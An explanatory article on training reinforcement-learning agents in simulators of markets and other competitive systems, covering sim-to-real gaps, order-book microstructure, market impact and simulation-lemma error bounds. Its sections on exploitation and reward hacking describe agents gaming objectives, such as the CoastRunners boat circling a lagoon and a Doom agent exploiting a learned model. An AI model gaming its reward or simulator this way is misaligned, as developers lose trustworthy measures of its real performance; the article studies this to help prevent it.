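# Training agents in simulators of competitive, asynchronous multi-agent systems, and how they exploit simulator errors

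## What it means for an agent to exploit its simulator

An agent exploits its simulator when it earns reward in training from a response that the real system would not give. Electronic markets, advertising auctions and shared computer networks are hard to simulate because many agents compete in them, act at different times and learn of each other's actions late. The simulator has to reproduce what competitors would do, and if it gets this wrong, an action that loses money in the real system can be profitable in training.

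### Reinforcement learning and its simulators

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and then faces a new state. The rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward rises. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, has five main parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after a given action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that makes later rewards count for less. The score of a policy π is its expected discounted reward:

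J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through an example in which an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, L, M and R. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering R earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From M, moving right is worth V(M) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M), because after a failed step the agent tries again one step later. This gives V(M) = 0.8/0.82 ≈ 0.976. The same calculation from L gives 0.857, and the best policy is to move right everywhere.

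Real problems need far more practice than this, often millions of trials. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why most of that practice takes place in simulators: real data are scarce, and a bad action can have unbearable consequences. Simulated data are also cheaper and quicker to produce, and a simulator can repeat the same scenario as often as needed. In trading, a live test gives the best evidence, but *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (Coletta, Jerome and colleagues, 2023) notes that academics can rarely run one and that it may be very expensive for firms. But training in a simulator also has a drawback, and *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) describes how a mismatch between simulator and reality passes into the agent that trains there.

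Unlike the corridor, a market contains other decision-makers. Developers often treat them as part of the environment, so their behaviour becomes part of T. According to Garrido-Merchán, this is correct when the other agents keep to fixed policies but wrong when they are learning too. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player who cooperates half the time earns 1.375 on average against an opponent who cooperates a quarter of the time. If that opponent starts to cooperate three quarters of the time, the player's average rises to 3.125, even though the player's policy and the rules are the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point formally and notes that such shifts also remove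 the guarantees that ordinary single-agent algorithms will converge.

A simulator for a competitive system therefore has to determine what the other agents do, either by replaying recordings of them or by running programs in their place. Both methods build an assumption about other people's behaviour into T, and the training algorithm treats that assumption like a law of physics.

### The sim-to-real gap and three ways to get one

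Da and colleagues define the sim-to-real gap of a policy π as

G(π) = (score of π in the simulator) − (score of π in the live system),

with both scores on the same measure. A positive G means that the simulator overstated the policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the same formula to agents built on large language models and similar systems, and trace the gap to differences in observation, action, transition or reward. A trading agent could suffer from all four at once. The prices it sees may already be out of date, its orders may arrive later than the simulator assumed, its competitors may respond differently, and the simulator may leave out the exchange's fees.

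For robots, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this difference in scores from the "reality gap", which is the difference between the simulator and the real environment. The size of one doesn't determine the size of the other. A simulator can be wrong about many things that a policy never encounters, and the paper says that successful transfer does not require an exact copy, which nobody can build.

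The same value of G can come from quite different failures. Some invented changes to the corridor show how.

In the simplest failure, the policy just scores lower live than in the simulator. Suppose that steps always succeed in the simulator but only 80% of the time in the real corridor. The agent learns to move right, which scores 0.900 from L in the simulator and 0.857 live. Moving right is still the best policy in the real corridor.

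Conditions may also change after training. In this case, the simulator was accurate during training, but the corridor floor later became more slippery, so steps succeed only half the time. The score drops from 0.857 to 0.744 because the agent trained for a less slippery floor.

An agent can exploit a simulator error only if the error lets it score higher in the simulator. Suppose a bug connects the two ends of the simulated corridor, so that a step left from L lands in R. Stepping left then scores 0.976, more than the 0.857 for walking right, so training will favour it. The real corridor has a wall to the left of L, so the agent walks into it forever and scores nothing.

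| Invented case | Simulator | Live | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps too reliable in the simulator | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.043 |
| Floor more slippery after training | 0.857 | 0.744 | 0.113 |
| False passage from L to R | 0.976 | 0 | 0.976 |

Exploitation cannot be identified from the size of G alone. If the floor had become almost impassable, the gap in the second row would have been close to the one in the third. Recognising exploitation requires tracing the source of the reward, and with the false passage, all of the reward came from a route that does not exist. Training also passed over the policy of walking right, which scored lower in the simulator but higher live.

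Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, turn that reversal into a definition. Two transition functions T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is the faulty simulator, T′ is the real corridor, π is stepping left and π′ is walking right, the inequalities are 0.976 > 0.857 in the simulator and 0.857 > 0 in the real corridor. The definition covers any reversal that is possible under the two models, even if no training run finds it.

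In a competitive system, exploitation is easy to mistake for a change in conditions, because competitors adapt. Robert Lucas described a version of this problem in economics in 1976, when he warned that policy rules based on an estimated model can fail once people adjust to the rules (the Lucas critique). A workable test is whether the change would have happened without the agent. If rival traders switch strategy for reasons of their own, conditions have changed, but if they are reacting to the agent's orders and the simulated traders never did, any profit that depended on that lack of reaction came from a simulator error.

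### How exploitation relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking is similar to simulator exploitation but better known. In reward hacking, the agent does well on the reward function its designer wrote but fails at the task the designer intended. Both fit the broader idea of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe in *Specification gaming* (2020) as meeting the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In simulator exploitation, the fault is in the simulator rather than the reward function.

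*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, sorts its cases by this distinction. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, developers used the game's points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The game worked as built, and the fault was in using points as the reward.

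In an experiment published in 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from shooting any fireballs, and it could also make fireballs vanish as they formed. The real game has no such feature. Ha and Schmidhuber attributed this behavior to the agent reaching situations unlike those in the network's training data, where the network's predictions were wrong.

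G differs between the two cases. The CoastRunners agent would earn the same points in any faithful copy of the game, so its gap in points is zero, and a developer would have to count finished races to notice the problem. A policy that relies on vanishing fireballs loses its score when it is run in the real game.

Some cases fall on the border between simulator exploitation and reward hacking. In early experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled their units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought competently for them. The developers fixed the boundary. Dharna and colleagues would have classed the episode as reward hacking if the developers had instead subtracted reward for leaving the area.

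The two overlap because, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove, every case of model exploitation can be restated as a case of reward hacking. They count, with discounting, how often each of the two policies in the definition takes each action in each state of the simulator. They then define a second reward function as the counts for π′ minus the counts for π. This reward is higher for actions that π′ takes more often, so π′ scores higher than π on it, while π still scores higher on the original reward. Which policy ranks higher now depends on the reward function instead of the environment.

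The reverse construction fails. If one reward gives 1 for action a₁ in every state and another gives 1 for action a₂, they favour repeating different actions, but no error in T can affect either score because neither reward depends on the state. The remedies also differ, since a better reward function does not correct a false passage. A table in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking and simulator bugs separately. The check for reward hacking is to look for a loophole in the reward, and the check for a simulator bug is to see whether a scripted policy can reproduce the behaviour.

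### The limit order book

Researchers have tested simulators for exploits most directly in exchange trading. All the major stock and derivatives exchanges use a limit order book, a list of unfilled buy orders (bids) and sell orders (asks). A limit order has a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book until someone trades against it or the trader cancels it. A market order has only a quantity and trades immediately against the best waiting orders.

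The small book below uses the best prices from an example by Coletta and colleagues, with some invented quantities.

| Side | Price ($) | Shares waiting, earliest order first |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 101 | 30, 20 |
| Ask | 100 | 12, 8 |
| Bid | 98 | 10, 25 |
| Bid | 97 | 40 |

The best bid is 98 and the best ask is 100, so the spread (the difference between them) is 2 and the midprice (halfway between them) is 99. If a market order to buy 40 shares arrives, the exchange fills it at the lowest price first and, within each price, in order of arrival. The buyer takes the order for 12 shares and then the one for 8 at 100, then 20 of the 30 shares at the front of the queue at 101, for an average price of 100.50. The best ask is now 101, so the spread has widened to 3 and the midprice has risen to 99.50.

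That rise is part of the order's market impact, the change in price that an agent's own orders cause. The rest comes from other traders, who see the purchase and may raise their prices, cancel orders or buy as well.

A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time. In the original book, it might place a bid at 98 and an ask at 100, earning 2 per share if both orders fill. Its new bid would be behind 35 shares already waiting at 98, so it might take a long time to fill. The market maker might also buy at 98 and then have the price fall before anybody takes its ask. A simulator that gets the queue or other traders' reactions wrong will misestimate both the income and the risk.

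The most common simulator for trading strategies is a replay, which runs recorded events in their original order whatever the agent does. The replay is realistic until the agent trades. After that, the recorded orders arrive in an order book that the traders who placed them never saw, and Coletta and colleagues note that those traders might not have placed them if the agent had really been trading.

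### A profit that exists only in the replay

In an invented example, an agent in a replay buys 10,000 shares at $100.01 and later sells them at $100.09. The replay leaves out the agent's market impact, so the profit is 10,000 × $0.08 = $800. Suppose that in the live market the agent's own buying and selling each worsen its average price by $0.05. It then buys at $100.06, sells at $100.04 and loses $200. G is $800 − (−$200) = $1,000.

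More training in the replay would make the problem worse. Each share earns 8 cents there regardless of the trade's size, so a larger trade always brings a larger reward, up to any limit the simulator imposes. If we assume for simplicity that the live price worsens in proportion to the size of the trade, a trade of q shares earns 0.08q dollars in the replay and 0.08q − 0.00001q² dollars live.

| Shares traded | Replay profit ($) | Live profit ($) | G ($) |
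|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 800 | −200 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,600 | −2,400 | 4,000 |

The 4,000-share trade earns the most in the live market, but the order of the three trades is reversed in the replay. Even the 4,000-share trade, which still makes money live, gets half its replay profit because the replay omits price impact. Asking how much of a policy's score comes from simulator error is therefore more useful than classifying the policy as an exploit or honest.

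Errors in ordinary replay could also make market making look harder to learn than it is. *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data* (2024) compares ordinary replay with data time travel, a form of replay that jumps to a recorded moment whose state and next events match what the agent has just done. Market-making agents learned different dynamics from the two methods and earned more with time travel.

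## Identifying what makes a system hard to simulate

Before building a simulator, a developer can check whether the system has features that make it hard to simulate. In *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data*, Vincent Ragel and Damien Challet identify such features in high-frequency trading: the agents compete and adapt to one another, they act at different times, their information and orders arrive late, single events cause strong and lasting reactions, and the records don't show who acted. Ragel and Challet warn that when all of these features occur together, no available model may be good enough to rule out an agent learning to exploit the model's flaws.

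### Competition and herding

In a competitive system, agents change their behavior when it stops being successful, and each change affects which behaviors succeed for the others. If agents learn too fast for the amount of information available, the system can become unstable. One form of instability is herding, in which a large share of the agents repeatedly take the same action.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Every day 100 drivers choose between two equally good roads, so the best split is 50 and 50. Let x be the number of drivers above 50 on the first road. A traffic report gives yesterday's x with an error e, and the drivers correct for it at a speed k:

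x(today) = x(yesterday) − k × (x(yesterday) + e)

If the reports are exact and k is 0.5, an excess of 10 drivers shrinks to 5 and then to 2.5. At k = 2.5 the drivers overcorrect, and the excess goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5. The system is stable only when k is below 2. Errors in the report cause swings well below that limit, because every driver hears the same report and reacts in the same direction. If the errors are independent from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 drivers, the standard deviation of x settles at 10 × √(k/(2 − k)), which is about 2 drivers at k = 0.1 and 17 at k = 1.5. If the report is one more day out of date, the limit on k falls from 2 to 1.

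Ragel and Challet add that acting asynchronously encourages agents to imitate each other, which leads to herding. Training several agents together in a simulator poses a similar problem. Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025), in *JaxMARL-HFT*, a simulator for training several trading agents at once, note that such training is often unstable and that the very low signal-to-noise ratio of financial data makes it more unstable.

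A developer can check for adaptation in data by looking for predictable behaviour and seeing whether other agents offset it. Lillo and Farmer, in *The long memory of the efficient market*, found such an offset on the London Stock Exchange. When past orders made further buying likely, incoming buy orders tended to be smaller relative to the shares on offer at the best ask, so each was less likely to push the price up.

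Average behaviour can still be very stable. Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi estimated how often each type of order follows a given state of the book for Pfizer shares, and got almost the same curves in four successive half-years (*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, 2026). This is encouraging for simulating the market as it was, but it doesn't show how traders would respond to a newcomer with a new strategy. If a simulator's competitors never change their behaviour, an agent can keep profiting from the same weakness, whereas live competitors could notice their losses and adapt.

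### Asynchronous action and latency

An exchange processes messages one at a time. If two traders try to buy the same shares, the trader whose message is processed first gets them, even if the other message arrives only a few millionths of a second later. The order of arrival therefore directly affects rewards, but the designer of a simulator in which agents take turns has to make up that order.

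Noble and colleagues found that the gaps between recorded events in four US stocks peaked sharply at about 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), rather than following the exponential distribution expected if events arrived independently at a constant rate. They attribute the peak to the time a market update takes to reach a computer next to the exchange, plus the time an order takes to come back. About 25% of events followed the previous one sooner than that, too soon to be a reaction to it.

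Some of those events probably came from traders reacting to the same earlier signal, and others were close together by chance. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the derivatives exchange CME, adds the possibility that the exchange's own systems release orders in batches. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing when every participant's order entered the exchange, and public data do not include those times.

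*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which never appear in order-book records. The average FTSE 100 stock had 537 races a day in which several firms tried to act on the same out-of-date price. These races accounted for about 22% of trading volume, and the winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The six most active firms won 82% of the races.

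A simulator that ignores races fills too many of the agent's orders. The error is probably largest for the best opportunities, since a signal strong enough to attract the agent also attracts its competitors.

Latency weakens the relationship between what an agent observes, what it does and what it earns. Suppose a market maker always chooses to buy at the best bid, and the best bid rises from 98 to 99. Its choice hasn't changed, but it now has to cancel its order at 98 and place another at 99. Until these messages arrive, the old order is still at 98, where somebody may trade against it.

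A developer can measure part of this delay by comparing the exchange's timestamp on each update with the time the agent's computer received it. The comparison should cover busy periods as well as quiet ones. According to *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026), the order-by-order data feed can run more than ten seconds late at peak traffic, while a simpler feed that refreshes every three seconds is hardly delayed. A simulator with a constant average delay would give the agent much fresher information at the market's opening than it would get in the real market.

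### The long memory of order flow

Mark each market order as +1 if it buys and −1 if it sells. In stock markets the marks are predictable, because buying tends to follow buying. Lillo and Farmer measured this for 20 London stocks from 1999 to 2002. The correlation C between the marks of two orders that were τ orders apart fell roughly as

C(τ) ∝ τ^(−α), with α ≈ 0.6.

The correlation declines slowly. About 6% of it, or 100^(−0.6), remains when the distance between orders grows from 10 to 1,000. If it halved every 10 orders, only 2^(−99) would remain, which is effectively zero. A process has long memory when α is between 0 and 1. In London, the correlations stayed statistically significant over several days.

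Either herding or single traders splitting large orders into many small ones could produce this pattern. *Why is equity order flow so persistent?* (Tóth, Palit and colleagues, 2011) compared the two explanations using London data that identified the exchange member behind each order. Over periods of less than a few hours, the persistence came overwhelmingly from splitting.

Sato and Kanazawa (2023), in *Can we infer microscopic financial information from the long memory*, reached the same explanation from nine years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records with account identifiers. Typically, 25% of traders split their orders, and those traders sent 80% of all market orders. The data also let them test a 2005 theory about metaorders, which are large orders carried out as a series of small ones. The theory assumes that the probability of a metaorder containing L small orders is proportional to L^(−β−1),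 and predicts that α = β − 1. For Toyota shares in 2020, β was about 1.62, which implies an α of about 0.62. Across the exchange, separate measurements of α and β agreed well with the prediction.

The review *Limit Order Books* (2010) describes a dissenting study by Axioglou and Skouras, who concluded that the long memory seen in London was an artefact of traders changing strategy once a day. Such changes can produce misleading results in the usual statistical tests, but they would not explain why α follows β so closely in Tokyo.

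Long memory is a problem for any simulator that chooses the next event only from the current state of the book. Noble and colleagues found that the basic version of their simulator reproduced the correlation over short distances but then lost it much too quickly. A market maker trained in such a simulator would underestimate the common risk that a small purchase it fills is the first from a large buyer who will keep pushing the price up.

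### Market impact and the square-root law

Metaorders also provide the best evidence on how strongly a market reacts to one participant. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, give the standard empirical formula, known as the square-root law:

I = σY(Q/V)^0.5

I is the average price change in the direction of the metaorder, and σ is the daily volatility, the typical size of a day's price change. Q is the number of shares in the metaorder, and V is the number the whole market trades in a day. Y is a unitless number that researchers estimate from data.

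For example, suppose that a share costs $100, σ is 2% of the price, the market trades 10 million shares a day and a fund buys 100,000 of them. With Y = 0.842, the average that Sato and Kanazawa found in Tokyo in a later study,

I = 2% × 0.842 × (100,000/10,000,000)^0.5 = 2% × 0.842 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17%,

so the purchase raises the price by about 17 cents. Buying four times as many shares would only double the effect, to about 34 cents. The invented trade in the previous section assumed for simplicity that impact grows in proportion to size, and real impact grows more slowly than that.

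The exponent is better established than Y. The later study, *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), measured the exponent 2,299 times across all of Tokyo's liquid stocks in two periods. The average was 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) fixed the exponent at 0.5 and estimated Y for Apple shares at 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. With the lower value, the fund in the example would move the price by only 7 cents.

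The law describes an average, and a trader would struggle to see it in a handful of trades. If the fund takes all day to buy, ordinary price changes of about $2 hide its 17-cent average effect. The fund would need roughly 1,270 such days for that effect to reach three standard errors, assuming the days are independent.

Part of the price change disappears after the buying stops. Nigmatulin and colleagues cite measurements in which impact falls to between one-half and two-thirds of its peak. The basic simulator of Noble and colleagues had two errors, since impact grew in proportion to the amount traded and did not fade afterwards. They fixed both by raising the probability of trades that go against the recent direction of buying or selling. In their tests, leaving out the agent's own impact overstated profits most for aggressive strategies.

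Researchers still disagree about the cause of the law:

- *The "double" square-root law* (2025) supports a mechanical origin. In Tokyo data, the impact of each small order grows with the square root of its own size and then fades with the inverse square root of time.
- Muhle-Karbe, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of order flow, market impact, and volatility*, derive the exponent from the persistence of order flow. They measure persistence by a number H₀, where 0.5 means no memory, and obtain an impact exponent of 2 − 2H₀. Their estimate of H₀ is about 0.75, which gives 0.5.
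- *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) examines an attempt to get the law from the size of random price fluctuations. The objection is that nothing in the argument makes the price move in the same direction as the order.

This disagreement matters for simulation because different mechanisms can produce the same average price impact. A simulator may match the square-root law on ordinary metaorders and still respond wrongly to an unusual sequence of orders, the kind a learning agent is likely to try.

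### Responses that nobody has recorded

Trading records only include traders' responses to orders that people actually sent, so we cannot determine from them how the same traders would respond to an order nobody has tried.

Suppose a dealer has always offered shares at $100, and no customer has ever bought more than 500 at once. Two rules fit these records equally well. Under rule A, the dealer always charges $100. Under rule B, the dealer charges $100 until somebody buys more than 500 shares at once, then charges $103 for the rest of the day. An agent has to buy 2,000 shares and pays a $100 fee for each purchase.

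| Agent's plan | Total cost under rule A ($) | Total cost under rule B ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Four purchases of 500 shares | 200,400 | 200,400 |
| Two purchases of 1,000 shares | 200,200 | 203,200 |

If the simulator uses rule A, training will favour the two large purchases because they save $200 over the small ones, but they will cost $2,800 more if the real dealer follows rule B. Further records of small purchases would not help distinguish the rules, because both give those records the same probability. A developer who starts out thinking that rule A is four times as likely as rule B will still think so after a million of them.

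*When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) uses a similar pair of games to prove a general result. One player chooses up or down, the other chooses left or right, and the first tries to maximise a payoff that the second tries to minimise. Up and left gives 0.25, up and right gives 0.5, and down and right gives 0.75. Down and left gives 0 in one game and 1 in the other, but the data never include it. The players' best strategies against each other are up and left in the first game, and down and right in the second. No algorithm can tell from the data which game is being played, however much data there is.

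Cui and Du also show that the data for a two-player game must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against everything the opponent could do. For a single agent in a fixed environment, covering the best policy can be enough. Market records rarely come close to the coverage required for a two-player game, since traders avoid most actions they expect will lose money.

Records of past metaorders, which are large orders split into smaller trades, provide some evidence of how a market responds to trading because they show how prices moved around those orders. But the traders chose when to trade, so the price changes weren't all caused by their orders. If a fund bought because it expected good news, some of the later rise would have happened without the purchase. To learn how the market would respond to a new action, a developer has to try it live or make assumptions about the other traders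 that the records can't confirm.

### What anonymous records leave out

The best public data from order-book markets number each order but don't name its owner. Four invented market orders illustrate the effect.

| Order | Type | Price ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy 100 shares | 10.00 |
| 2 | Buy 100 shares | 10.10 |
| 3 | Sell 100 shares | 10.20 |
| 4 | Sell 100 shares | 10.05 |

If one trader sent all four orders, that trader held up to 200 shares and made $15. If one trader sent orders 1 and 3 and another sent orders 2 and 4, the first made $20 and the second lost $5. If one sent orders 1 and 4 and the other sent orders 2 and 3, the first made $5 and the second made $10. If four different traders sent them, nobody has completed a round trip. There are 15 ways to divide four orders among an unknown number of traders, and 115,975 ways to divide ten.

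Each way of dividing the anonymous data among traders gives them different inventories and profits. To imitate a trader, a developer needs to know what the trader held at each decision, because someone with 200 shares to sell behaves differently from someone with none. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, needs the same information. Ragel and Challet conclude that it can't be used with anonymous data, which don't show the traders' states, their rewards or even how many traders there are.

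Anonymous data are still useful for estimating averages. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) reports that researchers who shuffled the trader identifiers at random and rebuilt metaorders from the shuffled data still recovered the square-root law. In an artificial market where the true owners were known, made-up metaorders also gave a realistic estimate of impact if the method for grouping trades was well chosen. Vasaikar's result for Apple also came from metaorders reconstructed from an anonymous feed, so it supports the law but doesn't show that each reconstruction is accurate.

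Estimates of who is in the market are less reliable. Sato and Kanazawa (2023) used correlations in anonymous order flow to estimate how many traders were splitting orders. Their estimates rose and fell with the true numbers but were consistently too low.

Anonymous orders are a bigger problem for some simulators than for others. Live traders usually can't see who sent an order either, and Muhle-Karbe and colleagues use this fact in their model, where the market reacts the same way to an original order and to someone's reaction to it. A simulator that produces only the combined flow of orders can also treat the two alike, but one that gives each competitor its own goals and inventory has to invent them, because anonymous orders can't be traced to individual traders.

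### How games and other systems compare

Board games and video games have been much easier to simulate. Chess has adaptive opponents, and a single move can change the rest of the game. But it lacks the other three properties, because players take turns, each sees the current board before moving, and the record shows who made every move. The rules also give the exact result of any move, including one that nobody has played. A program can therefore play both sides and generate any experience missing from the records.

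A single-player video game also usually lacks adaptive competitors. The software can wait for the agent at every step, so asynchrony and latency need not arise, and there is no missing identity to recover. An action may have lasting effects, but the game computes them, and the simulator can be the same program as the live system.

The table applies the checklist to these games and other systems. Its entries for networks and roads are general judgements, and particular cases will differ.

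| System | Adaptive competitors | Asynchronous action | Latency | Strong, lasting reactions | Missing identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Single-player video game | No | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Order-book trading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advertising auctions | Yes | Partly | Yes | Usually weak for one bid | Often |
| Shared networks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong but often brief | Partly |
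| Road traffic | Partly | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Cyber defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often |

In an advertising auction, bidders compete to show an advert to one person. Each auction has a deadline, which makes timing simpler than in an order book, but a bidder often can't see what its rivals bid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a bidding agent that Wu and colleagues trained in 2018 to spend a daily budget in fifteen-minute steps. They reported more clicks in tests on large real datasets, without any live traffic. Such a test can show that the agent bids well against past competition, but not how rivals would change their bids in response.

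Computers that share a network compete for capacity and detect congestion only after a delay, so they can overcorrect like the drivers in the first example. A queue of data often clears soon after the senders slow down, which gives the system a shorter memory than a stock market. The network's operator may be able to identify the senders, but each sender can mainly measure its own delays and lost data.

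Cameras can follow each vehicle on a road, so a developer can reconstruct most of what a driver was facing, but not the driver's destination or intentions. Most interactions are local and brief, although one driver braking in dense traffic can cause a jam that lasts for minutes. Unrecorded responses are a problem here too, because ordinary driving data contain few examples of how people react to a very unusual manoeuvre.

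Cyber defence is the field most similar to trading. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 25 specialists about training agents to protect computer networks. The defender sees only a small part of the network's state, and the machines run hundreds of processes and exchange data without coordinated clocks. Real attackers adapt, but most existing simulators give them a fixed strategy. Hicks and colleagues warn that defences trained against simple or predictable attackers will be brittle. They also warn that agents which learn from simulator artefacts may do very well in training but then behave unpredictably on a real network.

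## Estimating how much a simulator error can cost

A developer who knows a simulator's maximum error at each step can calculate an upper limit on the error in the simulator's scores. The calculation takes a few lines for one policy in a fixed environment. The limit becomes much looser when the simulator has to model several other agents, and it needs an extra term when those agents adapt to the policy.

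### The simulation lemma

The limit comes from the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They needed to know when an agent exploring an unknown environment had built a model good enough to plan with. Their version requires the error in every transition probability to stay below a threshold that shrinks with the square of the number of states, which makes it useless for an order book, where the number of states is enormous. Later versions use total variation, the share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states. If a price really rises or falls with probability 0.5, and the simulator uses 0.501 and 0.499, the total variation is 0.001.

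Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the simulator has the right reward function, and that its transition probabilities are wrong by at most ε in total variation for every state and action. Take one policy, and let Δ be the largest difference between its simulated and live values from any starting state. The current reward is the same in both, so the difference has to come from the next state. It has two parts:

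- The simulator may choose the wrong next state, with probability at most ε. A state can be worth anything from 0 (no reward ever again) to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) (the full reward at every step), so this part is at most ε/(1−γ).
- Even from the right next state, the simulator may misjudge the rest of the policy's score, by at most Δ.

Both parts arise one step later, so both are multiplied by γ:

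Δ ≤ γ[ε/(1−γ) + Δ], which gives Δ ≤ γε/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9. The maximum possible score is 100, so an error of one part in a thousand at each step could account for almost a tenth of it.

An agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of about 1/(1−γ) = 100 steps, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of this horizon. Errors in the reward matter much less. If every reward is wrong by 0.001, perhaps because of a mistake about fees, the score changes by at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

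The squared horizon also limits how finely a developer can divide time. Splitting each step into ten shorter ones raises γ to about 0.999 and the maximum score to 1,000. If the error per step stays at 0.001, the bound is 999. To bring the bound back to a tenth of the maximum, the developer has to cut the error to 0.0001. A simulator that processes every order separately therefore needs to be far more accurate at each step than one that advances a minute at a time.

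The derivation above overcounts. It lets the simulator misplace another ε of probability at every step, even after the simulated and live histories have already diverged. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two histories still have in common, which is at least (1−ε)^t after t steps. Their bound is

Δ ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε)),

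or 9.0 in the example. They also prove that no smaller bound always holds, using an environment with two states. One pays 1 at every step and the other pays nothing and has no exit. The two models differ only in whether the agent has a small chance of falling from the first state into the second. For example, if a simulator omits a 0.1% chance per step that an exchange bans the agent for good, it could give a score of 100 to a policy that is worth 91.0 live.

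The loss from choosing a policy in the simulator can be twice the simulator's error on any single policy. If the simulator underrates the best live policy by 9.0 and overrates another by 9.0, a developer who picks the overrated one could lose up to 18.0.

### What the worst case assumes

To reach the bound, each error has to replace the best possible future with the worst. Most errors do much less damage. An exact formula, which Jamieson uses in a University of Washington lecture on reinforcement learning, shows what determines the damage. For a correct reward function, it amounts to

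G(π) = γ × E[e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …],

where the average is over runs of the policy in the simulator. The error e at each step is the average live value of the simulator's next state minus the average live value of the real next state. If D is the largest difference in live value between any two states, e is at most εD, so

G(π) ≤ γεD/(1−γ).

If the agent can always recover from a wrong next state while losing only one reward, D is 1 and the bound falls from 9.9 to 0.099. D is likely to be small for a market maker that sells all its shares each evening, since most errors then affect only one day's profit. Reactions that last for hours or days, like the long memory of order flow, make D larger.

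### Modelling several other agents

Suppose the simulator reproduces the exchange's rules perfectly but has to model ten other traders. Given the current state, the traders choose their actions independently, and the simulator's model of each one has an error of 0.001. The real and modelled probability distributions over one trader's actions then overlap by 99.9%. For all ten traders together, the overlap can be as low as 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990, so the joint error can reach almost 0.01.

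| Other agents | Joint error, at most | Bound from the simulation lemma | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

With a maximum score of 100, a bound of 99 guarantees almost nothing. The tighter bound is only a little more useful, since a policy that scores 60 in the simulator could still score about 10 in the live system.

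These are also worst cases. If the agent's reward depends only on the total number of shares the other traders buy, an error that makes one trader buy too often can cancel one that makes another buy too rarely. A simulator of a hundred traders is therefore not necessarily ten times worse than a simulator of ten.

But assuming independence can also hide a much larger error. Suppose that in some state each of ten traders sells with probability 0.5. In the live market they all follow the same news, so either all of them sell or none does. A simulator that leaves out the news and has each trader decide separately gets every individual probability right. But it gives all ten selling at once a probability of 1/1,024, when the true probability is 1/2. Its joint error is 0.998. Testing the traders one at a time would not reveal the problem, and an agent trained in this simulator would hardly ever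 encounter a crash.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

The bounds so far use the largest error in any state, which developers rarely know. They usually measure the average error on recorded data, which can be small even when an agent can earn a very large reward by exploiting a single simulator error.

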